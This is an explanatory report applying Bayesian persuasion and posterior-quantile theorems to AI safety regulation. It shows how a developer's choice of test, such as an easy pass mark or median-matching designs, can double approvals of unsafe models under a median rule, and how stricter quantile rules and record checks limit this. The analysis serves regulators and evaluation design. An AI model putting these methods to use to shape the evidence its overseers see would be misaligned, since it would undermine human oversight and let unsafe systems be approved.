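# How the choice of safety tests can shift a regulator's median belief about an AI model

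## How a chosen test changes a rational regulator's belief

A regulator deciding whether to approve a new AI model cannot directly observe how safe the model is. It starts with an opinion and revises it after seeing test results. Often the developer, or an evaluator working with the developer, chooses the tests. Older fields have the same arrangement. Drug regulators, for example, rely on trials run by drug companies.

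Economists have shown that a developer can change a regulator's decision, within limits, through its choice of test, even if it tells no lies, publishes the design of each test beforehand and hands over every result. They call this Bayesian persuasion, which means influencing a rational decision-maker by choosing an experiment whose design and result are both visible. The limits depend on how the regulator turns a belief into a decision, and in particular on whether it acts on the average or the median of that belief.

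### Belief before and after a test

Suppose a regulator cares only about a model's safety level θ, the percentage of dangerous requests that the model refuses. The regulator does not know θ, but before any test it thinks θ is equally likely to be 20, 60 or 100. This belief is its prior. The cumulative distribution F describes the prior. F(x) is the probability that θ is at most x, so F(20) is 1/3, F(60) is 2/3 and F(100) is 1.

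The developer now sends the model one randomly chosen dangerous request and reports whether the model passed by refusing it. Economists define an experiment as a rule that gives the probability of each result at each safety level. In this experiment, a model at level 20 passes with probability 1/5, a model at level 60 with probability 3/5, and a model at level 100 with probability 1.

The regulator uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, the belief after the result. For each level, the regulator multiplies the prior probability by the chance of the observed result at that level, then divides by the sum of these products. For a pass, the three products are 1/15, 3/15 and 5/15. Their sum is 9/15, so the probability of a pass is 60%. Dividing each product by 9/15 gives posterior probabilities of 1/9, 1/3 and 5/9.

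| Safety level θ | Prior | Chance of a pass | Posterior after a pass | Posterior after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/9 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/9 | 0 |

The fractions come from Benoît, Dubra and Moore's *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2009), where the three levels are degrees of driving skill and a "fail" is an accident.

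To compare a belief with a required level, the regulator has to summarize it as one number. The mean, which weights each level by its probability, is 60 under the prior, about 78 after a pass and about 33 after a fail. The median, the value with half the probability below it and half above, is also 60 under the prior. It rises to 100 after a pass, because the lower two levels together hold only 4/9 of the probability, and falls to 20 after a fail.

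The q-quantile has probability q below it and 1 − q above it, and the median is the case q = 0.5. When individual levels have positive probability, as they do here, the definition has to be more precise. Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2024), in *Distributions of Posterior Quantiles via Matching*, count x as a q-quantile if the probability of falling strictly below x is at most q and the probability of x or less is at least q. After a pass, the 0.25-quantile is therefore 60. Under this definition, if a belief puts probability one half on each of two levels, both levels and everything between them are medians.

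A median rule approves the model if the posterior median is at least a required level t. A quantile rule uses the posterior q-quantile instead, so it approves the model if the probability of falling short of t is at most q. A mean rule uses the posterior mean. These rules can give different results on the same evidence. If t = 80, for example, a pass on the single-request test leads to approval under the median rule (the posterior median is 100) but not under the mean rule (the posterior mean is 78).

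### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard demonstration that an honest choice of test can sway a rational person. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start with a 0.3 probability of guilt. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness, but must by law report the full outcome.

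The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent. She always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation uncovers the whole truth. If the prosecutor chooses the investigation that gets him the most convictions, she convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows why he designed it as he did.

This example relabels one from Kamenica and Gentzkow, who did not discuss AI. A model is safe with probability 0.3. The developer wants approval whether or not the model is safe, and the regulator approves if "safe" is at least as likely as "unsafe". The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) pictures the original example as sorting defendants into two bins, and 100 models, 30 of them safe, can be sorted the same way. A perfect test puts the 30 safe models in the "pass" bin and the 70 unsafe ones in the "fail" bin. The regulator approves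 30 models and is certain about each, which is far more certainty than it needs. So the developer makes the test less accurate, until 10 unsafe models pass too. A pass now means a 30 in 40 chance of safety, and the regulator still approves. The developer can go on until 30 unsafe models pass, when a pass means a 30 in 60 chance, or exactly even odds. If one more unsafe model passed, the regulator would approve none.

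This is pooling, which means designing a test so that models with different safety levels get the same result and nobody can tell them apart. Here, the safe model always passes and the unsafe one passes with probability 3/7.

- Chance of a pass: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.
- Chance that a model is safe, given a pass: 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.
- Chance of a fail: 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4.
- Chance that a model is safe, given a fail: 0.

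No other test gets more approvals. The regulator approves only if at least half of the models with that test result are safe. Only 30 in 100 models are safe, so it can approve at most 60. By the same reasoning, the highest possible approval rate is twice the prior probability of safety, up to a prior of one half. At that point the regulator approves without any test, so the developer has nothing to gain by running one.

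The designed test doesn't make the regulator's decisions any more accurate. With the test, the regulator decides correctly on 70 models in 100, approving the 30 safe ones and rejecting 40 of the 70 unsafe ones. With no test, it would also have been right about 70 if it had rejected everything. The developer gets 60 approvals, twice as many as it would under a perfect test.

The example depends on a test that randomly passes unsafe models at a rate of 3/7, but a real test could produce the same pass rate without randomness. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, show that if the law allowed only investigations without randomness, the prosecutor would reveal everything and convictions would fall back to 30%. The restriction has this effect because the example has only two kinds of defendant, whereas real unsafe models differ from one another. If 30 of the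 70 unsafe models misbehave only in long conversations, a test made up of short ones passes exactly those 30 every time. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, similarly interprets randomness in school grading as a policy that lets something unrelated to ability, such as attendance, affect the grade.

### Why the average belief stays put and the median does not

Probability theory constrains the developer. The average posterior, with each possible result weighted by how often it occurs, must equal the prior. In the example, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors that satisfies this condition Bayes plausible. The condition makes sense because a regulator that expected the next test to make it more confident on average should already be more confident.

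Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that this is the only constraint. For any spread of posteriors that averages back to the prior, they show how to construct an experiment that produces it. The probability of a given result at a given safety level is the posterior probability of that level after that result, times the overall frequency of the result, divided by the prior probability of the level. For a pass by an unsafe model, that is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which is 3/7 again.

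The same constraint applies to the regulator's mean. The mean is the sum of each safety level multiplied by its probability, so if the probabilities average back to their prior values, the mean must too. In the single-request test, the posterior mean is 77.8 with probability 0.6 and 33.3 with probability 0.4, which averages to the prior mean of 60. Any one result can move the mean a great deal, and a developer can exploit a threshold on the mean, as the judge's case shows, but the developer cannot raise the mean on average.

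Unlike the mean, the median can shift on average. In the same test, the posterior median is 100 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, which averages 68, eight points above the prior median. If the developer instead uses a harsher test, a model at level 20 always fails. A model at 60 passes with probability 2/5, and a model at 100 passes with probability 4/5. The posterior median is still 100 after a pass and 20 after a fail, but the probability of a pass is now only 0.4, so the average posterior median is 52. Two honest tests of the same model, applied to the same prior, therefore give average posterior medians 16 points apart, although the average posterior mean is 60 in both.

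The gap opens because a median depends only on where the accumulated probability crosses one half. After a pass on the easier test, the regulator puts 5/9 on level 100, so its median is 100, the same as if it were certain of that level. Probability beyond one half doesn't change the median, so a test designer can shift the excess to another result and raise the median there. Econometricians know well that neither linearity nor the law of iterated expectations, the rule behind the averaging constraint, holds for quantiles, as *Smoothed GMM for quantile models* (2017) notes.

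Psychologists encountered the same effect in surveys where most people rank themselves above average at simple tasks. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argued that such data are consistent with perfectly rational updating, although researchers had taken them as proof of overconfidence. In the drivers' version of the table, three drivers in five have had no accident, and each of them correctly concludes that he or she is more likely than not in the top third. Three in five can place themselves there without error because each goes by the median of his or her own belief. Yang and Zentefis (2024), in *Monotone Function Intervals*, derived exactly how far a designer can take this effect for every quantile. Kolotilin and Wolitzky trace the bounds to the same counting argument that caps the judge's convictions at 60%.

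### What the argument assumes

Four assumptions carry these results, and they are not equally safe.

When developer and regulator share a prior, the averaging constraint holds from both points of view. If their priors differ, it still holds from the regulator's point of view but not from the developer's. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which a project is worth 1, 1.5 or 2. A bureaucrat gives these values probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, for an average of 1.7. The politician who designs the pilot study is much more pessimistic and gives them 85%, 10% and 5%. A study that shows only whether the value is 1.5 lowers the bureaucrat's average to 1.5 if it is and raises it to 1.83 if it is not. The bureaucrat expects no change on average, but the politician gives the favourable result a probability of 90% and so expects the bureaucrat's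 average to rise to 1.8. So when the two sides disagree, the designer can benefit from its choice of test even if the regulator acts on its mean.

The developer commits to a test in advance, the regulator sees which test it is, and the developer cannot distort the result. Kamenica and Lin point out that if the prosecutor could not commit, and could say what he liked after seeing the evidence, the judge would ignore him and always acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow's clearest real example of commitment is the drug trial, whose design the company must register before it enrols any patients. Openly choosing a blunt test differs from selective disclosure, in which a developer runs several tests and shows only some of the results.

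The regulator updates its belief correctly, which includes allowing for the developer's motives, and this protects it against some distortions. For example, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats an AI benchmark score as the sum of the model's true quality, a systematic bias and noise, and a regulator that knows the size of the bias can subtract it. The regulator can't correct for pooling this way, because a pass by a safe model looks the same as a pass by an unsafe one. A regulator that took every pass at face value would fare worse than the judge.

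Finally, the argument assumes that the developer can choose any experiment. No existing test exposes every danger of an AI system, but Kamenica and Gentzkow answer that one can define the unknown quantity as the result of the best test available. The developer then chooses how much less informative to make its own test. The assumption that nobody else tests is more doubtful. In the example, a pass leaves the judge exactly undecided, so even a little independent evidence would be useful to the judge, and the prosecutor would have to plan for it.

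If the developer cannot commit but the other assumptions hold, the 60% is still an upper limit on what it can get from a rational regulator that shares its prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication, including one in which the sender may stay silent or lie, gains the sender more than an openly chosen experiment does.

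## A regulator who reports the median of its belief

Suppose that after testing each AI model, the regulator publishes one number, the median of its belief about the model's safety level θ. Safety levels now run from 0 to 1, and before any test the regulator considers every level equally likely. This uniform prior has cumulative distribution F(x) = x, and its median and mean are both 0.5.

A regulator has good reason to publish the posterior median if its loss is proportional to the size of its error, because the median then has the lowest expected loss. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the posterior mean is best. If overstating safety causes more loss than understating it by an equal amount, the best figure is a lower quantile, such as the 0.05-quantile when the loss is nineteen times as large. The median also requires only a ranking of safety levels, so the steps on the scale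 don't have to be equal in size.

Let H(x) be the probability, before the test, that the published median will be at most x. Each test determines an H. If the test discloses θ exactly, the published median is θ and H is the same as F. If the test reveals nothing about θ, the regulator always publishes 0.5, and H jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5. A developer that chooses the test is in effect choosing H from a set of possible functions, and economists now know exactly which functions are in that set.

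### The limits on posterior quantiles

Yang and Zentefis and Kolotilin and Wolitzky proved the result for every prior F on a bounded range and every quantile q. Some test produces the distribution H of posterior q-quantiles exactly when, at every x,

max{0, (F(x) − q)/(1 − q)} ≤ H(x) ≤ min{F(x)/q, 1}.

With a uniform prior and a regulator who reports the median, this condition becomes max{0, 2x − 1} ≤ H(x) ≤ min{2x, 1}. Neither paper deals with safety tests; this report applies their theorem to an AI regulator.

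A low H means that low medians are rare, so the lower bound is the developer's best case. At that bound, the published medians are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, like the safety levels of the safer half of all models. At the upper bound, they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, like the safety levels of the less safe half. So a developer can make the published medians look as if only the safer half of models had applied, but no better than that.

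To see why no test can break these bounds, suppose the regulator will publish a median of 0.2 or less with probability p. Whenever it does, it believes there is at least an even chance that θ is 0.2 or less. Its beliefs must average to the prior, so the prior probability that θ is 0.2 or less is at least p/2. That prior probability is 0.2, so p is at most 0.4.

The general argument uses the same step twice:

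- With probability H(x), the posterior q-quantile is at most x. The regulator then puts probability at least q on levels up to x. Averaging over all results gives F(x) ≥ q × H(x), which is the upper bound.
- With probability 1 − H(x), the posterior q-quantile is above x. The regulator then puts probability at least 1 − q on levels above x. Averaging gives 1 − F(x) ≥ (1 − q) × (1 − H(x)), which rearranges to the lower bound.

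Kolotilin and Wolitzky call these Markov-type inequalities, after a standard result that limits how often a quantity can be large when its average is fixed.

### A test that reaches every allowed distribution

The harder half of the theorem is that every H within the bounds really is available. Kolotilin and Wolitzky prove it with a single test design, which they call median matching. For the uniform prior, the developer builds it as follows:

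1. Split the safety scale at the prior median, 0.5.
2. Pair each level x in the lower half with the level x + 0.5 in the upper half, so that 0.1 goes with 0.6 and 0.3 goes with 0.8.
3. Design the test so that both levels in a pair give the same result, and different pairs give different results.

After the test, the regulator knows only that θ is x or x + 0.5. Both were equally likely beforehand, so each now has probability one half, and every number from x to x + 0.5 is a median of that belief. For example, a regulator that has narrowed θ down to 0.3 or 0.8 could report any number from 0.3 to 0.8 as its median.

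If the regulator always publishes the top of the range, its figures are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, which is the developer's best case. If it always publishes the bottom, they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. To produce any other allowed H, the regulator has to publish the 2x-quantile of H after the result for x. As x runs evenly from 0 to 0.5, 2x runs evenly from 0 to 1, so the published figures have the distribution H.

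This works only if the 2x-quantile of H always lies between x and x + 0.5, because otherwise it would not be a median of the regulator's belief. The two bounds on H guarantee this. At any point y below x, H(y) is at most 2y, which is less than 2x, so the quantile cannot be below x. At x + 0.5, H is at least 2(x + 0.5) − 1 = 2x, so the quantile cannot be above x + 0.5.

Suppose H is the distribution under full disclosure, where the published medians spread evenly from 0 to 1. The rule is then to publish 2x, where x is the lower of the two possible levels, so a regulator that knows only that θ is either 0.3 or 0.8 publishes 0.6. The published figures have exactly the same distribution as under full disclosure, so nobody could tell from them alone which of the two tests was used, yet they miss the true level by 0.25 on average.

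For other quantiles, the design pairs each level below the prior q-quantile with one above it, and the regulator ends up assigning probability q to the lower level. With a uniform prior and q = 0.25, a level x below 0.25 is paired with 0.25 + 3x. A model at 0.1 then gives the same test result as one at 0.55, and the regulator assigns probability 1/4 to 0.1 and 3/4 to 0.55.

Other pairings can also reach the extremes. If the test gives the same result for x and 1 − x, the regulator can again publish figures spread evenly over the upper half or the lower half. But this pairing can't produce a list with half its figures below 0.25 and half above 0.75, as median matching can, because a model between 0.25 and 0.75 can only receive a median in that same range. Kolotilin and Wolitzky prove that, when the prior has a positive density throughout its range, median matching is the only design that reaches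 every allowed distribution.

### Breaking the ties

So far the developer's best case has depended on the regulator choosing the highest of many medians, which the regulator has no reason to do. A cautious regulator would publish the lowest, and the developer's best case would then become its worst.

The developer can remove the regulator's choice of median with a small change to the test. Suppose the test reveals the exact level of a random 2% of the models in the lower half, while the other 98% still give the same result as their partners in the upper half. When the regulator knows only that θ is 0.3 or 0.8, the odds are now 98 to 100, or 49.5% for 0.3 and 50.5% for 0.8, so the only median is 0.8.

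The change hurts the developer very little. The regulator publishes a figure in the upper half for 99% of models, averaging 0.75, and a figure in the lower half for the other 1%, averaging 0.25, so the overall average is 0.745.

Kolotilin and Wolitzky do the same for any allowed H that has a density. They mix in a small share e of full disclosure, which gives the distribution (1 − e)H + eF and a single median after every result. The developer can make e as small as it likes. Yang and Zentefis reach the same conclusion another way, showing that if the prior covers an interval without gaps, requiring unique medians rules out only distributions on the boundary of the allowed set. A regulator therefore gains almost nothing from a policy of publishing the lowest median when there are several.

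### How far the published figure can move

The average published median can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, the averages of values spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. If ties go against the developer, it can come arbitrarily close to 0.75 but not reach it. The average posterior mean stays at 0.5 under every test. The table compares four tests, using a model whose true level is 0.3.

| Test | Median published for a model at 0.3 | Posterior mean for the same model | Average median, all models | Average mean, all models |
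|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No information | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median matching, tilted up by 2% | 0.8 (98% of the time) | 0.55 (98% of the time) | 0.745 | 0.5 |
| Median matching, tilted down by 2% | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.255 | 0.5 |

In both of the last two rows, the regulator thinks 0.3 and 0.8 are about equally likely, so the mean barely changes. But the median jumps by half the length of the scale because one level has 50.5% of the probability instead of 49.5%.

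A developer can get most of this effect with a small number of possible test results. Suppose a pass/fail test passes the safest quarter and the least safe quarter of models, and fails the middle half. With a tiny tilt toward the safest quarter to break the tie, the median is about 0.75 after a pass and 0.5 after a fail, for an average of 0.625. With N equally common grades built the same way, the average is 0.75 − 1/(4N), which is 0.725 for ten grades.

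These tests are peculiar, though, because they give the worst models the same grade as the best. More natural designs shift the average median far less. Suppose a test sorts models into bands, so that a safer model never gets a lower grade. Under a uniform prior, the median and mean of each band are both its midpoint, so the average median stays at 0.5. Noise makes little difference. Suppose the developer sends two dangerous requests and the model passes if it refuses at least one. Two thirds of models pass. The posterior median is about 0.653 after a pass and 0.206 after a fail, so the average is 0.504. To get the average anywhere near 0.75, the developer needs some way to make very unsafe models look like very safe ones.

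Someone reading a long list of published medians might take the middle one as typical instead of averaging them. Yang and Zentefis derive what they call the law of iterated quantiles for this middle figure. It is a counterpart to the law of iterated expectations, but much more permissive. The median of the posterior medians can be any point in the prior's interquartile range, which runs from the level with a quarter of the probability below it to the level with three quarters below it. In the developer's best case, for instance, H(x) = 2x − 1 reaches one half at x = 0.75, so that median is 0.75.

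For a uniform prior this range is again 0.25 to 0.75, but for other priors the average and the middle figure generally have different ranges. The developer has less room when the regulator knows more at the start. If a quarter of the regulator's initial belief is below 0.45 and a quarter is above 0.55, for example, the middle published figure has to stay between those two values whatever the developer does.

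In the general version of the law, the τ-quantile of the posterior q-quantiles can be anywhere from the prior's qτ-quantile to its quantile at q + (1 − q)τ. If a cautious regulator publishes the 0.05-quantile of its belief, the middle figure on the list can be anything from 0.025 to 0.525, compared with a prior 0.05-quantile of 0.05. The possible rise is larger than it is for the median, but most of it comes from the effect of learning on a cautious figure. Full disclosure would already put the middle figure at 0.5, so the test designed to raise it most adds only 0.025. For a regulator that publishes its median, such a test adds 0.25 over full disclosure.

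### Why full disclosure is never the only best choice

Incentives cannot fully fix the problem if the developer's reward depends only on the published median. Yang and Zentefis show that, for a continuous prior that covers a bounded interval, no such reward makes full disclosure the developer's only optimum.

Kolotilin and Wolitzky's solution to the developer's problem shows why. Under median matching, the developer's favourite distribution has the regulator publish, for each pair, whichever figure between x and x + 0.5 the developer values most. The distribution under full disclosure corresponds to publishing 2x. For this to be the only optimum, the developer would have to prefer 2x to every other available figure for practically every pair. For the pair 0.25 and 0.75, 2x is 0.5, and for the pair 0.3 and 0.8, it is 0.6. Both figures are available for both pairs, so the developer would have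 to prefer 0.5 to 0.6 for the first pair and 0.6 to 0.5 for the second, which is impossible because its reward depends only on the figure.

Suppose instead that the regulator publishes the mean, and that the developer's reward is the square of the published figure, so an increase is worth more near the top of the scale. Any test that gives several levels the same result replaces them with their average, and the square of an average is less than the average of the squares. The developer therefore does best with full disclosure, which gives an average reward of 1/3, compared with 1/4 for a test that reveals nothing. If the regulator publishes the median, full disclosure still gives 1/3, but median matching gives up to 7/12.

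The mean and the median also lead to different results in the opposite case, where the developer wants the published figure to be as close as possible to 0.7 and its loss is the square of the gap. If the regulator reports the mean, the developer should reveal nothing, because any spread in the figures adds to the loss. The regulator then publishes 0.5, and the loss is 0.04. If the regulator reports the median, 0.7 is an available figure for every pair with x between 0.2 and 0.5. The regulator can then publish exactly 0.7 for 60% of models and something between 0.5 and 0.7 for the rest, which reduces the average loss to about 0.005.

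Yang and Zentefis also point out that when the regulator reports the median, the developer's best test depends only on how the developer ranks the possible figures, at least when its reward has a single peak. For example, a developer that always prefers a higher figure has the same best test however much it cares about the top of the scale. The regulator can therefore predict the shape of the test without knowing much about the developer's finances, which it could not do if it published the mean.

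### Publishing quartiles as well

A regulator could publish more than one summary of its belief. *Persuasion, Posteriors & Polymatroids* (Nguyen and Vohra, 2024) shows what a test designer can do when all three quartiles of the posterior matter and the safety scale has a finite number of levels.

They treat designing a test as a shipping problem. Each safety level is a supplier whose stock is its prior probability, and each test result is a customer. For a result to have a particular median, half of the customer's order must come from levels on one side of that median and half from the other. A theorem that David Gale published in 1957 shows that such shipments are possible exactly when no group of customers orders more than the suppliers that can reach it have in stock. For a single quantile, Gale's condition reduces to a finite version of the two bounds above.

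The calculation for three quartiles is only slightly longer. For any level k below the first published quartile, the regulator puts between 0 and 0.25 of its belief on levels up to k. The limits are 0.25 and 0.5 between the first quartile and the median, 0.5 and 0.75 between the median and the third quartile, and 0.75 and 1 above the third quartile. F(k) must lie between the average lower limit and the average upper limit, taken over all the test results. Nguyen and Vohra prove that if this holds at every k, with a small adjustment for ties, some test produces exactly the desired mix of quartiles.

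If the prior is uniform and the regulator publishes the average of its three quartiles, their conditions imply that the developer can move the long-run average of that figure only between 0.375 and 0.625, which is half the range available for the median alone. Publishing the quartiles separately also helps. The developer can still push the median up to 0.8 for a model at 0.3, but the first quartile then stays at 0.3, so anyone who sees both figures knows that the regulator is close to undecided between a poor model and a good one.

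### Electoral districts and self-ranking surveys

Economists came to this theorem from two older problems, the first of which was drawing electoral districts. A party that controls the map divides a fixed population of voters into districts of equal size. If each district elects the candidate its median voter prefers, voters correspond to safety levels, districts to test results, and each district's median voter to the posterior median. The party cannot change the population of voters, just as a developer cannot change the prior.

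*Optimal Gerrymandering* (Friedman and Holden, 2008) starts with an example in which a Republican must divide voters, spread evenly from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, into two districts. On election day a random swing moves every voter by the same amount, so a voter at 0.5 votes Republican 75% of the time and a voter at 0 does so half the time. If the mapmaker spreads her supporters evenly, the median voter in both districts is at 0 and she wins one seat on average. If she puts all the voters above 0.5 in one district with an equal number of opponents, the median voter there is at 0.5 and she wins 1.25 seats on average. The pass/fail test with an average of 0.625 works the same way on a different scale.

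Friedman and Holden find in their general model that a mapmaker with precise enough information about voters should match extreme opponents with a slightly larger group of extreme supporters, then work inwards from both ends. The extra supporters serve the same purpose as the 2% tilt in the test. As an example of how lopsided real maps can be, Friedman and Holden note that Florida, Michigan and Pennsylvania were evenly divided states, but together sent 39 Republicans and 20 Democrats to the 109th Congress. The law of iterated quantiles also implies that if the median legislator decides what passes, a mapmaker can bring about any policy within the interquartile range of the voters' views, and none outside it.

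The match with real elections is imperfect. Using precinct-level returns from recent US House elections, Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2023) estimate that uncertainty about individual voters matters more than the common swing. The mapmaker then does best to concentrate her opponents in a few districts, and the traditional strategy of packing some opponents together and spreading the rest thinly is close to optimal. When individual voters are unpredictable, a district's outcome depends on a blend of the median and mean of its voters' positions rather than the median alone. Regulators may also blend the two, for example by publishing a median but lowering it when the average looks bad. In their work on quantiles, Kolotilin and Wolitzky say nobody yet knows whether an equally simple theorem exists for measures between the median and the mean.

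The second problem was how to interpret the self-ranking surveys. Benoît and Dubra worked out exactly which results are possible when rational people answer with their medians. The share who place themselves in the top x% must be less than 2x%, so nearly everybody can claim to be in the top half even if everyone is rational. But if 65% of people place themselves in the top 30%, they exceed the 60% limit, and some of them must be wrong about themselves in a way that luck and limited information can't explain.

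Real people have exceeded even these loose limits. Moore, Benoît and Dubra (2014) designed two experiments around this model, using easy quizzes. The participants placed themselves higher than the model allows for a rational population that cares only about money.

### Checking a regulator's record

Outsiders can use the same reasoning to check a regulator. Suppose it has assessed many comparable models and published a median at or above some level t for 80% of them. This means it gave each of those models at least an even chance of being at t or above. If its beliefs were sound, at least half of those models, or 40% of the total, must truly be at t or above. At least half of the other 20%, or 10% of the total, must be below t. The true share at or above t should therefore be between 40% and 90%.

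Yang and Zentefis use the corresponding bounds to infer what voters think from the politicians they elect. For a regulator, the bounds make it possible to check its judgement against later evidence. If incidents, independent testing or long use show that only 30% of the models were at t or above, the regulator's beliefs were miscalibrated. Its prior may have been too optimistic, it may have misunderstood the tests, or somebody may have tampered with the results. The check can't distinguish between these explanations, but it rules out test design alone, because a designer who follows the rules of Bayesian persuasion can get the true share down to 40% but no lower.

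For the same reason, passing the check does not show that a regulator's tests were good. If 80% of the medians clear t but only 41% of the models do, the regulator's beliefs could still be perfectly rational, and the developer could have chosen tests that push the share of medians above t almost as high as rational beliefs allow.

The check is much tighter if the regulator publishes a more cautious figure, such as the 0.05-quantile. If 80% of those figures clear t, then for each of those models the regulator is at least 95% confident that it clears t, so at least 76% of all the models must actually clear t.

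The check needs only the overall share of models that turned out to be safe enough. If investigators can trace the outcome for each model, they can do better by checking only those whose median cleared t, at least half of which should be at t or above. In a small sample, the share can still fall below half by chance. With 40 such models, a regulator with sound beliefs would see 14 or fewer at t or above up to about 4% of the time, if the outcomes are independent. *Testing for Overconfidence Statistically* (Jin and Okui, 2018) develops a formal procedure for applying limits of this kind to survey data, and a similar one could be written for a regulator's record.

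Independence is the assumption least likely to hold for AI models, because many of them share training data and methods. A single unknown flaw can therefore affect a whole generation of models. A regulator with sound beliefs could then be wrong about most of the models on its list, and a long list would give investigators much less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

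## A regulator who approves above a fixed level of belief

Most regulators have to either approve an AI model or reject it. Suppose a regulator uses a quantile rule, approving a model if it believes the chance that the model falls short of the required level t is at most q. Under the median rule, q is 0.5, so the regulator approves even a model that it thinks is as likely as not to fall short. People who judge a gamble by a quantile of its outcomes instead of the average would naturally follow such a rule. Yang and Zentefis's theorem covers these quantile maximizers.

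The developer wants only approval and gains nothing extra if the regulator's belief ends up far above t. The theorem on posterior quantiles then gives the highest probability of approval that any test can produce. The approval formula and the figures for AI models below come from this theorem, again with a uniform prior from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise.

### The highest approval rate

Call a model safe if θ is at least t. The prior probability that a model is safe is 1 − F(t). The regulator approves a test result only if at least a share 1 − q of the models with that result are safe. So if it approves a share A of all models, at least (1 − q) × A are both safe and approved. That cannot be more than the share of models that are safe to begin with, so

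A ≤ min{1, (1 − F(t))/(1 − q)}.

The developer can reach this limit with a test that passes every safe model and just enough unsafe ones to make up a share q of all passes. If there aren't enough unsafe models to reach that share, the regulator approves everything.

This is the prosecutor's problem with a different threshold. The exact safety level no longer matters, only whether it is above or below t. The regulator approves when the probability of safety reaches 1 − q, whereas the judge convicts when the probability of guilt reaches one half.

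With t = 0.7, 30% of models are safe, and the results under a median rule match those of the two-bin example:

| Test | Approved | Approved and safe | Approved and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Developer's best test | 60% | 30% | 30% |

Without a test the median is 0.5, so the regulator refuses every model. With the developer's best test, half of its approvals are wrong.

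### An easy test is enough

The developer needs only an ordinary exam with a low pass mark to double its approvals. It doesn't have to give very unsafe models the same results as very safe ones, as it did to push the average published median close to 0.75.

Suppose the test passes every model with θ of 0.4 or above and fails the rest, and everyone knows the pass mark. After a pass, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, so the median is 0.7. The regulator therefore approves the 60% of models that pass, and no test can get a larger share approved. If the developer lowered the pass mark to 0.39, the median after a pass would be 0.695 and the regulator would approve nothing.

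A developer could plausibly build such a test, for example by using only crudely worded dangerous requests, which a mediocre model can refuse as reliably as a good one.

Because the test sorts models into two bands, it leaves the average posterior median at 0.5. Switching to the mean wouldn't help the regulator, because the posterior mean after a pass is also 0.7. With the same required level, the regulator would approve the same 60% of models.

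Median matching pairs each level x below 0.5 with x + 0.5. It also gets 60% of models approved, but the approved unsafe models are different. The regulator approves unsafe models between 0.2 and 0.5 and refuses those between 0.5 and 0.7. A median rule does not depend on how far below t an unsafe model falls.

Sellers have other reasons to favour easy tests. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study a seller who chooses a test privately, can hide the result, and gets a price equal to the product's expected value. Some tests produce no usable result, so buyers cannot tell whether a seller who discloses nothing failed a test or has no result to disclose.

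In equilibrium, the seller picks the test that would give it the lowest price for staying silent if buyers knew its choice. If another test would make that price even lower, the seller could secretly switch to it, disclose the good results, and still get the old, higher price when it stayed silent. This favours pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass. For example, if quality is uniform from 0 to 1 and half of all tests produce no result, this implies a pass mark of about 0.41. A pass mark of about 0.62 would minimise the average squared error between price and quality.

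DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make prices more informative by setting a minimum standard for certification. Sellers in their model can hide failures, which Bayesian persuasion rules out, so their argument for expecting easy tests is separate from the one based on Bayesian persuasion.

### Asking for more confidence

The developer's best pass mark depends on q. If the test passes every model at or above c, the probability that a passing model falls short of t is (t − c)/(1 − c). Setting this equal to q gives c = (t − q)/(1 − q). For t = 0.7, the results are:

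| Allowed chance of falling short, q | Pass mark | Approved | Approved and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.684 | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.697 | 30.3% | 0.3% |

Going from a median rule to a 5% rule cuts wrong approvals by about 95%, and the regulator still approves every safe model. The developer has no reason to make safe models fail, because each one that passes allows more unsafe models to be approved with it. A median rule allows one unsafe model to be approved for every safe one, while a 5% rule allows one for every 19 safe ones.

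All this assumes the developer can set the pass mark exactly where it likes. A stricter rule looks less attractive when tests are inaccurate.

### When the regulator already leans towards approval

Suppose the required level is only 0.4. The prior median is 0.5, so under a median rule the regulator approves every model without a test, and 40% of its approvals are wrong. The developer does best by running no test, or one that reveals nothing important. Full disclosure would reduce approvals to 60% of models.

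Someone who wants the model refused, such as a rival company or an evaluator that builds its reputation by finding dangers, would choose different tests. The regulator refuses only if it thinks the model's chance of falling short is more than q, so the probability of refusal cannot exceed F(t)/q. Here that limit is 0.4/0.5, or 80%, so the regulator approves at least 20% of the time.

A very hard exam almost achieves this. If the pass mark is 0.79, 79% of models fail, and their median level is 0.395. The regulator knows that slightly fewer than half of these models are safe, so it refuses them all.

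So with the same prior and the same rule, the approval rate can be anywhere from about 20% to 100%, depending on who designs the test. The range is different for other rules and required levels:

| Required level and rule | Hostile evaluator | Full disclosure | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.4, median rule | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| t = 0.4, 5% rule | 0% | 60% | 63.2% |
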